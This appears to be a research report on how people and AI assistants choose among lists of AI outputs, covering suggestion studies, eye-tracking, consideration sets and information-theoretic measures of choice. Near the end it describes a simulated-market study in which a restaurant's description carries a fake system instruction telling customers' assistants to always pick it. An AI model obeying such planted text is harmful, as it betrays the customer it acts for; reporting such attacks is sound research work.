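AI outputs are also often near copies of one another. Unlike 50 different flats, one model's 50 answers to the same request tend to share their structure and much of their wording. If the messages' values have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, they differ half as much as the values of unrelated options would. In the earlier example of search costs, halving the spread cut the number of options worth comparing from six to three.

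### Six phrases for an email

The early experiments on parallel suggestions used models far weaker than today's. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, asked 156 people to write four short emails, such as a birthday greeting to a manager. When a writer paused, the language model GPT-2 suggested phrases of up to four words to continue the text. Each person wrote one email without suggestions and the other three with one, three and six suggestions at a time.

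| | 1 phrase | 3 phrases | 6 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from which the writer took a phrase and kept it | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Time to choose a phrase | 2.4 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Chosen phrases that the writer then edited | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Time to finish the email | 188 seconds | 209 seconds | 247 seconds |

If each phrase had an independent 10% chance of being right, writers would have taken one from 27% of the lists of three and 47% of the lists of six. The real increase was much smaller. The model put its most likely phrases first, so the added ones were probably worse. Writers also ignored many lists and kept typing, so making those lists longer made no difference.

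In lists of six, writers picked the first phrase 5.8% of the time, the second 4.1%, the third 2.8%, and the last two 1.6% each. The first three phrases got about 70% of the picks. The better phrases were probably at the top, so these figures don't measure position bias. The first phrase was also the easiest to take, since writers could accept it with the tab key but had to move down the list to reach the others.

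The choosing times give a rough idea of how effort grows with the length of a list. Going from one phrase to three added 1.6 seconds, and going from three to six added 1.5. The second increase would have been 2.4 seconds if each phrase took the same extra time, and 1.0 if effort grew with the logarithm of the list's length, as Dong and colleagues assume. But these times cover only the lists from which writers took something, and the researchers logged key presses and clicks, so the data don't show how many phrases anyone read.

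In a pilot with 30 other people, participants could ask for up to 20 phrases at once. They mostly tried the smallest and largest settings, and afterwards said they would prefer about four. Non-native English speakers took phrases from 17% of the lists, compared with 12% for native speakers, and gained more from longer lists. Reading a list is more worthwhile for people who find it hard to write the sentence unaided.

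### Ten ways to write the same code

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant released in 2021, originally showed one suggestion in grey at the cursor. Programmers could also open a pane with up to ten alternatives. For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers talk through what they were doing as they used Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes each.

When programmers knew what they wanted to write, they screened suggestions in seconds, looking for a function name they expected or the overall shape of the code. One participant wanted a function that calls itself and immediately rejected a version that used a loop, without checking whether it worked. Another dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds.

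The programmers usually opened the pane of suggestions when they didn't know how to proceed, and 14 of the 20 did so. One programmer read the first suggestion closely, skimmed the rest, and looked for a similar one if the first had a fault. Another assumed that the pane listed the best match first. Both judged the other suggestions against the first.

Some programmers also treated repetition across suggestions as a cue. One, who was using an unfamiliar networking library, saw that several suggestions all called the same method and accepted the first, reasoning that Copilot must have seen the pattern often. Repetition shows what a model tends to write, but it is good evidence that the code is right only if the model's mistakes vary from one suggestion to the next rather than recur.

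Five participants disliked having the alternatives in a separate window. One of them spent a long time trying to work out how the alternatives differed and wanted the tool to highlight the differences. When suggestions are nearly identical, most of the effort of choosing goes into finding the differences. At least five programmers took only parts of a suggestion, and one combined pieces of several. Unlike someone choosing a flat, a person choosing code or text can combine parts of several options, so more than one suggestion can contribute to the result.

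Barke and colleagues aimed to build a theory by closely observing 20 participants, 15 of them academics. Their study is therefore better evidence of what programmers sometimes do than of how often they do it.

### What people go by instead of price and brand

**Length** can count for or against an option. In the email experiment, each extra character made a phrase about 2% more likely to be picked from a list of three and 1.3% more likely from a list of six, so ten extra characters raised its chance by roughly 22% or 14%. This preference may be sensible, since a longer phrase saves more typing. But the programmers who already knew what they wanted found long suggestions distracting, because they had to stop and read them.

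The first lines of an AI answer get more attention than the rest. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams and mouse movements to track how 59 online workers read answers from models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The workers asked about topics they chose and saw either one answer or two side by side. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over them. With longer answers, they spent more of their time on the early part, and some people barely read the answers.

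Layout changed where workers looked. In the right-hand answer they concentrated on the opening words, but in the left-hand answer they concentrated on the end of the first line and the start of the next lines. Webcam tracking is imprecise, so the exact spots are uncertain. Workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, so people in a hurry may read even less of a long answer.

**Formatting** has weaker support as a cue. Chang and colleagues randomly told the models to answer in bullet points, and knowing which answers followed this instruction did not help them predict which ones people preferred. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, a 2025 case study, had business users check data analyses written by an AI system. When the answers were formatted, the users described the AI's methods more fully, often following its outline. But formatting substantially improved their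 detection of only one flaw, a simple one in which the AI tested a single price instead of finding the best price in a range.

Being **first in the list** isn't always an advantage. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants read one version of a research abstract critically and then chose among three: one by a person, one by a person with AI editing, and one by an AI system. They chose the version they had read first only 22% of the time, below the 33% expected by chance. The researchers suggest that close reading had made them more critical of it.

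That fits the email and code results if being first mainly makes people more likely to read an option. A phrase at the top of a list benefits when people skip the others, but an abstract that everyone has read doesn't get this advantage. Clicks and bookings on Expedia's randomly ordered lists followed the same pattern.

**Information about the author** can help people choose, somewhat as a brand does. In *LLM or Human?*, 55% of participants chose the AI-edited abstract when they knew how each had been written, but they chose the three kinds about equally often when they had to guess. This information doesn't help someone choose among fifty drafts from one assistant, because they all have the same author.

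### Two at a time

Most eye-tracking studies of AI outputs use only two options, partly because AI companies train their models on people's choices between pairs. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people 60 pairs of AI-made images each, along with the text prompt the images were meant to match. Participants had no time limit and took 11 seconds on average to choose.

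| | Chosen image | Other image |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 2.30 seconds | 2.13 seconds |
| Fixations | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Return looks | 3.3 | 2.9 |

People examined both images almost equally, and which one they looked at first did not predict their choice. About a second before they pressed the key, their gaze moved towards the image they chose. As with the snacks, they may have decided first and then looked at their choice. People who were unsure switched between the images 0.38 times a second, compared with 0.31 for those who were confident.

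In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 people reading two AI-written answers one after the other and then choosing between them. The participants read preferred and rejected answers differently. Participants in such experiments see every option, so the results can't show which ones people would skip in a long list.

Showing a long list as a series of pairs might therefore make people examine more of it. Das (2026) argues in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* that they would also choose better. A person compares two options, keeps the winner, compares it with the next option, and so on. In his example, someone choosing among coffee, tea and juice likes coffee best. When all three are shown together, they overlook coffee 40% of the time, so they pick it 60% of the time. In pairs, coffee wins each comparison with a probability of 0.9, so it wins both 0.9 ×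 0.9 = 81% of the time.

These figures are assumptions. The paper has no participants, and Das writes that he could not test the hypothesis for lack of data. In his algebra, a person who notices each option with probability p notices all three at once with probability p³. Two rounds of pairs require them to notice an option four times, which has probability p⁴. With p = 0.7, that is 34% for the full list and 24% for the pairs. Pairs do better only if people pay more attention to each option when there are two, in this case noticing it at least 77% of the time.

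On a list of 50, a person doesn't need to notice every option to pick the best, only the best one itself. Suppose they look at a random 20 and judge those perfectly. They find the best option 40% of the time. With successive pairs, the best option has to win every comparison from the moment it appears:

| Chance that the best option wins a comparison | Winner stays on | Knockout rounds |
|---|---|---|
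| 99% | 78% | 94% |
| 95% | 35% | 74% |

In a knockout among 50 options, people compare the options in pairs, then compare the winners, until one is left, so the best one faces at most six others. If the winner of each comparison instead stays to face the next option, the best one might face 49. Both formats take 49 comparisons. At 11 seconds each, a person could get through 50 images in about nine minutes, but 50 messages would still take 37 minutes to read. No known experiment compares showing AI outputs in pairs with showing them as a full list and records what people examine, so it isn't known whether people would finish the comparisons.

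### Eight suggestions, half of them flawed

A writing assistant may offer a list of changes and let the writer accept any number of them, not just one. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested how students in a data science course at an American university handle such a list. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it, all on the screen at once.

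The researchers had designed four of the suggestions to be sound and four to be flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fake references, and another recommended an irrelevant source of data. The third misinterpreted possible results, and the fourth gave the wrong structure for a proposal. One group of students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and a second group also had to write a short reason each time.

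| | No reasons | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 65 | 64 |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Average number accepted, out of eight | 5.8 | 5.1 |

The written reasons made students better at telling good suggestions from flawed ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and flawed suggestions rose from 16 percentage points to 45. The share of students who accepted everything also fell. That fall could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it isn't needed to explain the result. Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, acceptance of flawed ones was about 49% without reasons and 30% with them.

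Requiring students to decide on each suggestion separately did not seem to help. In a third group, students could accept the whole list with one choice, and 32% did. In the group that decided one by one, 31% accepted all eight suggestions. They took a median of 53 seconds, less than 7 seconds per suggestion, compared with 120 seconds for the rest of their group.

Many of the written reasons were vague, such as "worth adding". Of the students who rejected the suggestion with the invented theory, 14 mentioned that it might be false, while 18 objected only that it contradicted or didn't suit their argument. Rejecting the suggestion therefore doesn't show that a student had found the flaw.

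Tao and colleagues caution that real assistants make far fewer bad suggestions, so only the difference between the groups is meaningful, not the acceptance rates. They also can't say why writing reasons helped. It may have been the extra time this took, or being asked for reasons may have hinted that something was wrong with the list. The exercise was ungraded, and students might check suggestions more carefully when their work is graded.

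### Picking the best of many ideas

Someone who asks for 50 names for a café or 50 research ideas can read the whole list in a few minutes. The difficulty is judging which idea is best, since they can't try them all out. If the ideas' true values follow a normal distribution, and the person's judgement of each idea has a correlation of r with its true value, the expected value of the idea they pick is r times the expected best of the list:

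| Ideas read | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 2.25 |

A good judge who reads five ideas does better on average than a poor judge who reads all 50. Going from 10 ideas to 50 adds 0.21 for the poor judge, while becoming a good judge and still reading only 10 would add 0.62. How much a person gains from a long list therefore depends on r. None of the experiments described here measures r by having people pick the best of many AI ideas and comparing their picks with independent ratings.

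When the AI system listed alternative methods it could have used, the business users who checked data analyses often found these too technical to evaluate. Some correctly recognised an alternative as an improvement, but others did not. Options that nobody picks can still be useful, however. In four of the tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, and the flaws were not directly related to the alternatives. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* suggests that seeing alternatives may have made people think harder about the answer in front of them.

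People may also differ in what they think they are choosing. In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), participants saw several results that an AI agent could have reached by analysing data in different ways. Seven described treating the spread of results as a sign of uncertainty, five relied on the middle result, and four looked for the one correct analysis. One chose the analysis that best matched their beliefs. Someone choosing that way from 50 analyses instead of a few would nearly always find one they agreed with.

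Participants rarely thought of alternatives on their own, so a person is unlikely to ask for a different approach if the assistant doesn't list one.

### How many of the options people examine

No study found for this report counts how many options people examine in a list of tens of AI outputs, though one may exist. The studies above used shorter lists, with at most six phrases for the email writers in the main experiment, up to ten suggestions for the programmers, and eight for the students. They also didn't track how many of the listed options entered the seen set or the consideration set.

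Stated preferences are the nearest substitute. *LLMartini* (2025), a paper on a tool for comparing and combining answers from several AI models, reports that 63% of the users asked said comparing three to five models was enough, though they added that it depended on the task. They described looking over the answers' overall structure, comparing them, and often merging parts of several. Three to five is close to the size of many consideration sets for shampoo or cars. But it is what people say they want, and it refers to different models, whose answers may vary more than 50 drafts from a single model.

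Records of what people finally use don't reliably show which options they evaluated either, because people can use text they haven't properly read. In *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 62 people wrote an announcement or a post with GPT-5.4 and then answered multiple-choice questions about facts in their own final text. The researchers designed the test because AI-written details can end up in a document without its author taking them in. Someone who picks one draft from a list of 50 may have only skimmed the draft they picked.

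## What fraction of an AI's list a choice ranges over

The studies of snacks, cameras and search results give rough limits on how many of the 50 flats a person's choice ranges over. The fraction depends on whether we count the flats the person looks at, those they check against a screening rule, or those they seriously compare with others.

### Three answers for 50 flats

A person might see between 7 and 25 of the 50 flats. The low figure comes from the click model for search results, if people have a 10% chance of giving up after each flat that doesn't satisfy them. The high figure is extrapolated from the snack study without a deadline, in which people probably looked at about half of the options in the largest sets.

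Someone who screens by eye can check only the flats they see, and may check fewer, because they can glance at a photo without taking in the price. If they instead set a price filter with a limit of 120 euros, the booking page checks all 50 prices, including those of flats they never see. A filter can therefore screen the whole list, but only on one or two features.

People compare far fewer flats than they see. The 46 average consideration-set sizes that Hauser and Wernerfelt tabulated range from 2 to 8, and the middle half of camera buyers also looked at 2 to 8 models. Hauser (2011), in *A marketing science perspective on recognition-based heuristics (and the fast-and-frugal paradigm)*, estimates that people consider roughly 10% of the brands on the market. For 50 flats, that would be five. The percentage falls as the number of options grows, though, and car buyers consider under 2% of vehicles.

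| What happens to the flat | Flats out of 50 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees it | 7 to 25 | 14% to 50% |
| The person screens it by eye | up to 25 | up to 50% |
| A filter tests it | 50 | 100% |
| The person compares it seriously | 2 to 8 | 4% to 16% |

Several rows can apply to the same person. Someone who filters a list of 50 flats by price, scrolls past 20 of those left and reads the pages for five has screened 100% of the list, seen 40% and compared 10%.

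### The same choice in bits

Coverage shows how many flats reach a stage, while bits of selection show how much of the narrowing happens there. Bits can be added across stages. Picking one flat from 50 takes log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. Cutting the list from 50 to 5 takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 of them, and picking one of the five takes the other 2.32.

By this measure, comparing five flats does 41% of the work of choosing, although it covers only 10% of the list. The two figures differ because every halving counts as one bit, whether it removes 25 flats or one. The share falls more slowly than coverage as the list grows:

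| Flats on the list | Coverage if the person compares five | Bits to pick one flat | Share of bits from comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 5.64 | 41% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 7.64 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 9.97 | 23% |

Each doubling of the list adds one bit to the information needed to single out one flat. If the person still compares five flats, the process that picked those five always supplies the extra bit.

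These sums treat the five flats as equally likely to be chosen, which is probably wrong. Suppose the person takes the first flat 74% of the time, as AI Mode users did with their groups of recommendations, and each of the others 6.5% of the time. The uncertainty about the final pick, called entropy, is the average of log₂(1/p) over the outcomes, where p is the probability of each. It falls from 2.32 bits to 1.35, so the comparison adds little to what an observer could have guessed from the order.

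A flat that barely passed the screen may also be less likely to be chosen than one that passed easily. *An information-theoretic 2-stage, 2-decision rule, choice model* (1995) treats it as a key question whether the first stage of a two-stage decision strongly influences the final choice probabilities or only reduces the number of options.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Marketing researchers have long used entropy to measure how much a consideration set reveals about a choice. Hauser's 1978 paper *Testing the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Significance of Probabilistic Choice Models* set out the method. A choice model gives probabilities, such as a 40% chance that someone buys a particular deodorant, but the person either buys it or doesn't. Hauser therefore measured a model's usefulness as the percentage of entropy it removes.

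A researcher can first predict people's brand choices from market shares alone, then add which brands each person considers, and finally add how much each person likes those brands. The researcher records how much each addition improves the predictions. According to Hauser and Wernerfelt, Hauser found that consideration sets accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty, and a standard logit model based on people's stated preferences between pairs of brands accounted for the other 22%.

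Suppose there are 32 equally popular deodorants and a person considers four of them. Before the researcher knows anything, the uncertainty is log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Knowing the four brands cuts it to 2 bits, so the consideration set removes 3. If those 3 bits are 78% of what can be explained, the preference model removes about 0.85 more, and 1.15 bits remain that neither explains. (Apart from the 78%, the numbers are illustrative.)

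The 80% figure covers only explainable uncertainty. If someone buys one deodorant 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, even a perfect model of their habits leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. In the example, the consideration set removes 78% of the explainable uncertainty but only 60% of all the uncertainty. So the claim that consideration explains 80% of choice is too strong without this qualification. Hauser also notes that the 80% figure comes from one study of deodorants.

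Hauser's method favours the consideration set because it counts the set before preferences. People tend to consider brands they like, so the set and preferences overlap, and the method assigns the overlap to whichever comes first. Even so, a forecaster who knows the set knows most of what can be known about the purchase. For the 50 flats, knowing which five the person compares removes 3.32 of the 5.64 bits of uncertainty, or 59%.

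### Who supplied the 3.32 bits

One way to find out whether the person's wishes or the assistant's ordering narrowed the list is to imagine changing one and keeping the other fixed. If someone with different wishes would have compared the same five flats, the wishes did not determine which flats were compared. Likewise, the order did not determine them if the person would still have compared the same five after the assistant shuffled the list.

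| How 50 flats become five | Bits from the person's rule | Bits from the system's order or cues |
|---|---|---|
| The person sets filters that only five flats pass | 3.32 | 0 |
| Filters leave 15 flats, and the person opens the first five | 1.74 | 1.58 |
| The person looks at the first 20 flats and keeps the five cheapest | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| The person opens the first five flats and stops | 0 | 3.32 |
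| The person opens the five flats marked "top pick" | 0 | 3.32 |

In the fourth row, the person decides how many flats to open, but the assistant's order determines which ones. If the person had asked for the list in order of price, the bits would be theirs, because the order would follow their own rule.

Even a person's own filter works only if the assistant's data are right, and the rule behind it may come from someone else. Hauser describes a car buyer who considers only coupes and convertibles from Audi, BMW or Chrysler. That rule could come from those firms' advertising or from how a salesperson presented the cars, although buyers can also override such influences. An assistant that opens its list with "the main choice here is between a sea view and a low price" may shape a person's rule in much the same way.

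People also work out their rules while they choose. In experiments by Hauser, Songting Dong and Min Ding, people described or revealed their rules for picking products in several demanding tasks, in varying order. The later tasks predicted much better which products people would consider a week or more afterwards. One participant said that comparing the features had made them realise what they preferred. Hauser concludes that people learn their rules by thinking hard about a decision, and that the rules then last. Someone who first learns what they want in a holiday flat from an assistant's list may well use the same rule for their next holiday.

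Even a filter that people choose themselves can misrepresent what they want. Hauser says he screened on price when he last bought a vehicle, although he would surely consider a Maybach limousine for $10,000. He used price as a shortcut to the kind of car he wanted because he knew that very cheap cars were unlikely to have the right features. A person who asks for flats between 80 and 120 euros because cheap ones are usually shabby would miss a beautiful flat reduced to 60.

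The person's request also supplies some bits of information before the list appears. Dong and colleagues measure this information by how much the request changes the assistant's probabilities for what the person wants. If a request narrows eight equally likely kinds of flat to two equally likely ones, it supplies log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

Suppose a booking site lists 800 flats in a town. A person's request for two bedrooms cuts these to 400 (1 bit), and the assistant picks 50 of them (3 bits). The person looks at the first 20 (1.32 bits), narrows them to five (2 bits) and books one (2.32 bits). Choosing one flat from 800 takes 9.64 bits. The person supplied 5.32 of these and the system 4.32, counting the cut from 50 to the first 20 as the system's. Drafts and slogans have no fixed number of candidates, so for them the calculation can only start from the list.

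### What the screening costs in quality

Bits measure how much a selection narrows the field, but not how well. If the flats' values follow a standard normal distribution, as before, the best of 50 averages 2.25 and the best of five chosen at random averages 1.16.

Now suppose the person compares the five flats that score best on a cue, such as guest rating, that has a correlation of 0.5 with value. These five average 1.71 on the cue, so their average value is half that, about 0.85. Their values still vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.89, so choosing the best of the five adds about 1.04 (1.16 × 0.89). The total is about 1.9.

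| How the person arrives at one flat | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Compares all 50 | 2.25 |
| Compares the top five on a cue with a correlation of 0.5 | 1.89 |
| Sees a random 20 and compares the top five of those on the same cue | 1.65 |
| Compares the top five on a worthless cue | 1.16 |
| Compares the top five on a cue with a correlation of −0.3 | 0.61 |

A cue with a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variation in value, but it recovers two-thirds of what the person would lose by comparing a random five. Most people can probably find a cue that good. The last row is worse than chance, which could happen if the flats at the top of the list were those whose owners paid the highest commission and offset the cost by offering worse flats. All the rows except the first and third involve the same 3.32 bits of screening, but their results range from 0.61 to 1.89.

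Hauser gives a reason to think familiar brands are often good. A company earns back its advertising only if buyers return, so a company with a poor product has less reason to advertise heavily. Buyers can then take a well-known name as a sign of quality. This argument is weaker for holiday flats, because few guests book the same one twice. The owner of a bad flat can pay for a high position and earn the money back from new guests every week, at least until bad reviews deter them.

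### Looking at all three of three

If an assistant picks three flats from 50 candidates and the person studies all three, coverage of the list is 100% at every stage. But the assistant has supplied 4.06 bits of the choice and the person only 1.58.

If the assistant picked the three flats using the cue with a correlation of 0.5, the best of them is worth 1.71 on average. The person would get 1.89 by screening all 50 on the same cue and comparing five, so full coverage gives a slightly worse result here than 10% coverage. An assistant could also raise coverage from 10% to 100% by deleting 45 flats from the list, even if the person read the same five pages. One can therefore learn little from the coverage of a short list without knowing how many options there were to begin with, and usually only the assistant knows that.

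An advantage of a short list is that people with only three flats to look at may read all three pages properly, which makes them more likely to notice that one has no kitchen. When the options are drafts, the assistant may have written only three, so the list may not leave any out.

### Whether picking from a list leaves the person in control

One argument for AI systems that only advise is that the person keeps control because they make the choice. The argument relies on four premises:

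1. Nothing happens until the person picks an option.
2. The person can judge the options they pick from.
3. The options differ in the ways that matter to the person.
4. A person who dislikes the list can filter it, reject it or ask again.

If an assistant only advises, nothing happens until the user picks an option, so a bad flat on its list does no harm if nobody books it. This protection disappears once the assistant can also pay.

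Dong and colleagues argue that making several recommendations reduces bias, since people can choose the one that suits them. They cite Castro and colleagues (2024), who show that when people's tastes differ, an assistant that makes only one recommendation can bias the outcome. But several recommendations reduce this bias only if people evaluate them, and people may not bother even when they can. Dong and colleagues also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that people rely too much on AI predictions even when these come with explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the ease of accepting it. If they are right, people would judge options more carefully if checking took less effort.

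The third premise is the easiest to overlook. A long list can leave the person no say over the one thing the system's designer cares about. Suppose all 50 flats belong to one letting agency that pays the assistant's developer. The person has 5.64 bits of choice over the street, the balcony and the price, but none over which agency gets the money. Similarly, someone can choose freely among 50 messages to a flat's owner that all apologise for asking.

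On the other hand, a list can give people options they would not have thought of. When Hauser asks his MBA students to name deodorants, they can rarely name more than three, but recognise twenty or more when he reads out a list. Without the assistant, a person might choose among the two or three places they remember from earlier holidays. In that case, the assistant's list gives them more to choose from, even though the assistant controls what is on it.

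Defenders of advisory systems can reply to the objections above that people have ways to correct a bad list. The three usual replies differ in strength:

**Filtering** is the strongest method when the assistant has accurate data, because it applies the person's rule to all 50 flats with almost no effort. It can move most of the 3.32 bits from the system to the person. But people can filter only on features the assistant has recorded, and a filter can't bring back a flat the assistant left out.

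**Rejecting everything** sets a minimum on the result. Suppose the person could return to last year's hotel, which is worth 1.0 to them on the same scale. The best of five random flats is worse than the hotel 42% of the time, and taking the hotel in those cases raises the expected result from 1.16 to 1.35. This works only if the person has a good alternative and knows what it is worth. Rejecting a list also gives the assistant little information. Someone who rejects one list in ten conveys an average of 0.47 bits per list by accepting or rejecting it.

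**Asking again** helps if the new list is different. If the person compares five random flats from each of two lists, the expected best rises to 1.54, but the effort doubles. A second request can also bring back the same options, as with the language models that recommended the same five drills every time. A more specific request, such as "quieter, and away from the harbour", is more useful because the person supplies new information.

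It isn't clear how often people do any of these things. In the AI Mode study, participants took the assistant's shortlist without outside checks in most tasks, although they were choosing for an imaginary friend. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that people control whether to act on anything on the list, and which of the options they compare to choose. They control which options they compare only if they do the screening themselves or check how the assistant did it.

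### Handing the screening to a second AI

A person could ask a second AI system to go through the 50 flats and pick five. The system can read 50 descriptions in seconds but may not look into all of them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how AI assistants shop in a simulated market where other AI agents represented the businesses.

The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A restaurant customer might want crispy flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. The search results gave only names and descriptions, so the assistant had to message a restaurant to learn its prices and whether it had live music. It could then accept an offer and pay.

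The researchers scored each purchase as the value of meeting the customer's needs, set at twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. If the plate costs $11 on average, a restaurant that meets every requirement and charges $10 leaves the customer $12 better off. A restaurant that charges $10 but lacks the live music the customer required leaves them $10 worse off, because partial matches have no value.

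Bansal and colleagues then varied the number of search results between 3 and 100. They call these results the consideration set, but in this report they are the presented list. The businesses an assistant contacts are closer to a consideration set. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they were offered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception and messaged all of them.

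The customers also did worse with longer lists. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 cut their total gain by 4.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the least affected model. The loss was 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Contacting more businesses didn't reliably help.

The researchers suspect that messages from unsuitable businesses cluttered the assistants' working text and made an early offer more likely to be a poor one. All the models strongly favoured the first offer, which gave businesses that replied quickly a 10 to 30 times advantage over those offering better quality. Assistants that received only the three best-matching businesses did much better, and two models came close to the best possible result.

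An AI screener can therefore compare few options and favour whatever comes first, as people do. But the researchers used simple assistants, invented businesses and models from 2025, so a more careful system may do better. The scoring is also stricter than most holidays require, since a flat can be good without a balcony.

Sellers can also address a second AI directly, because it reads text they have written. In one of the attacks that Bansal and colleagues designed, a restaurant's description contained a fake system instruction for customers' assistants to always choose that restaurant. A person scrolling past would probably find the instruction odd.

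A second system adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first system's ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with value, and the person compares its top five flats. The expected value of their choice is 1.89. If a second system's scores also have a correlation of 0.5 with value, and its errors are unrelated to the first's, ranking the flats by the average of both scores raises the expected value to about 2.03. If the second system is a copy of the first, the expected value stays at 1.89.

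The person can check either system by reading about a few of the flats it discarded. Suppose they compare the five it kept with five random ones from the other 45. If the screening was no better than chance, the best of the ten will be a discarded flat half the time. If the screener's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with value, that happens about one time in six. One such result proves little, and the check doubles the reading. But someone who uses the same screener every week would notice over a few months if discarded flats were often the best.
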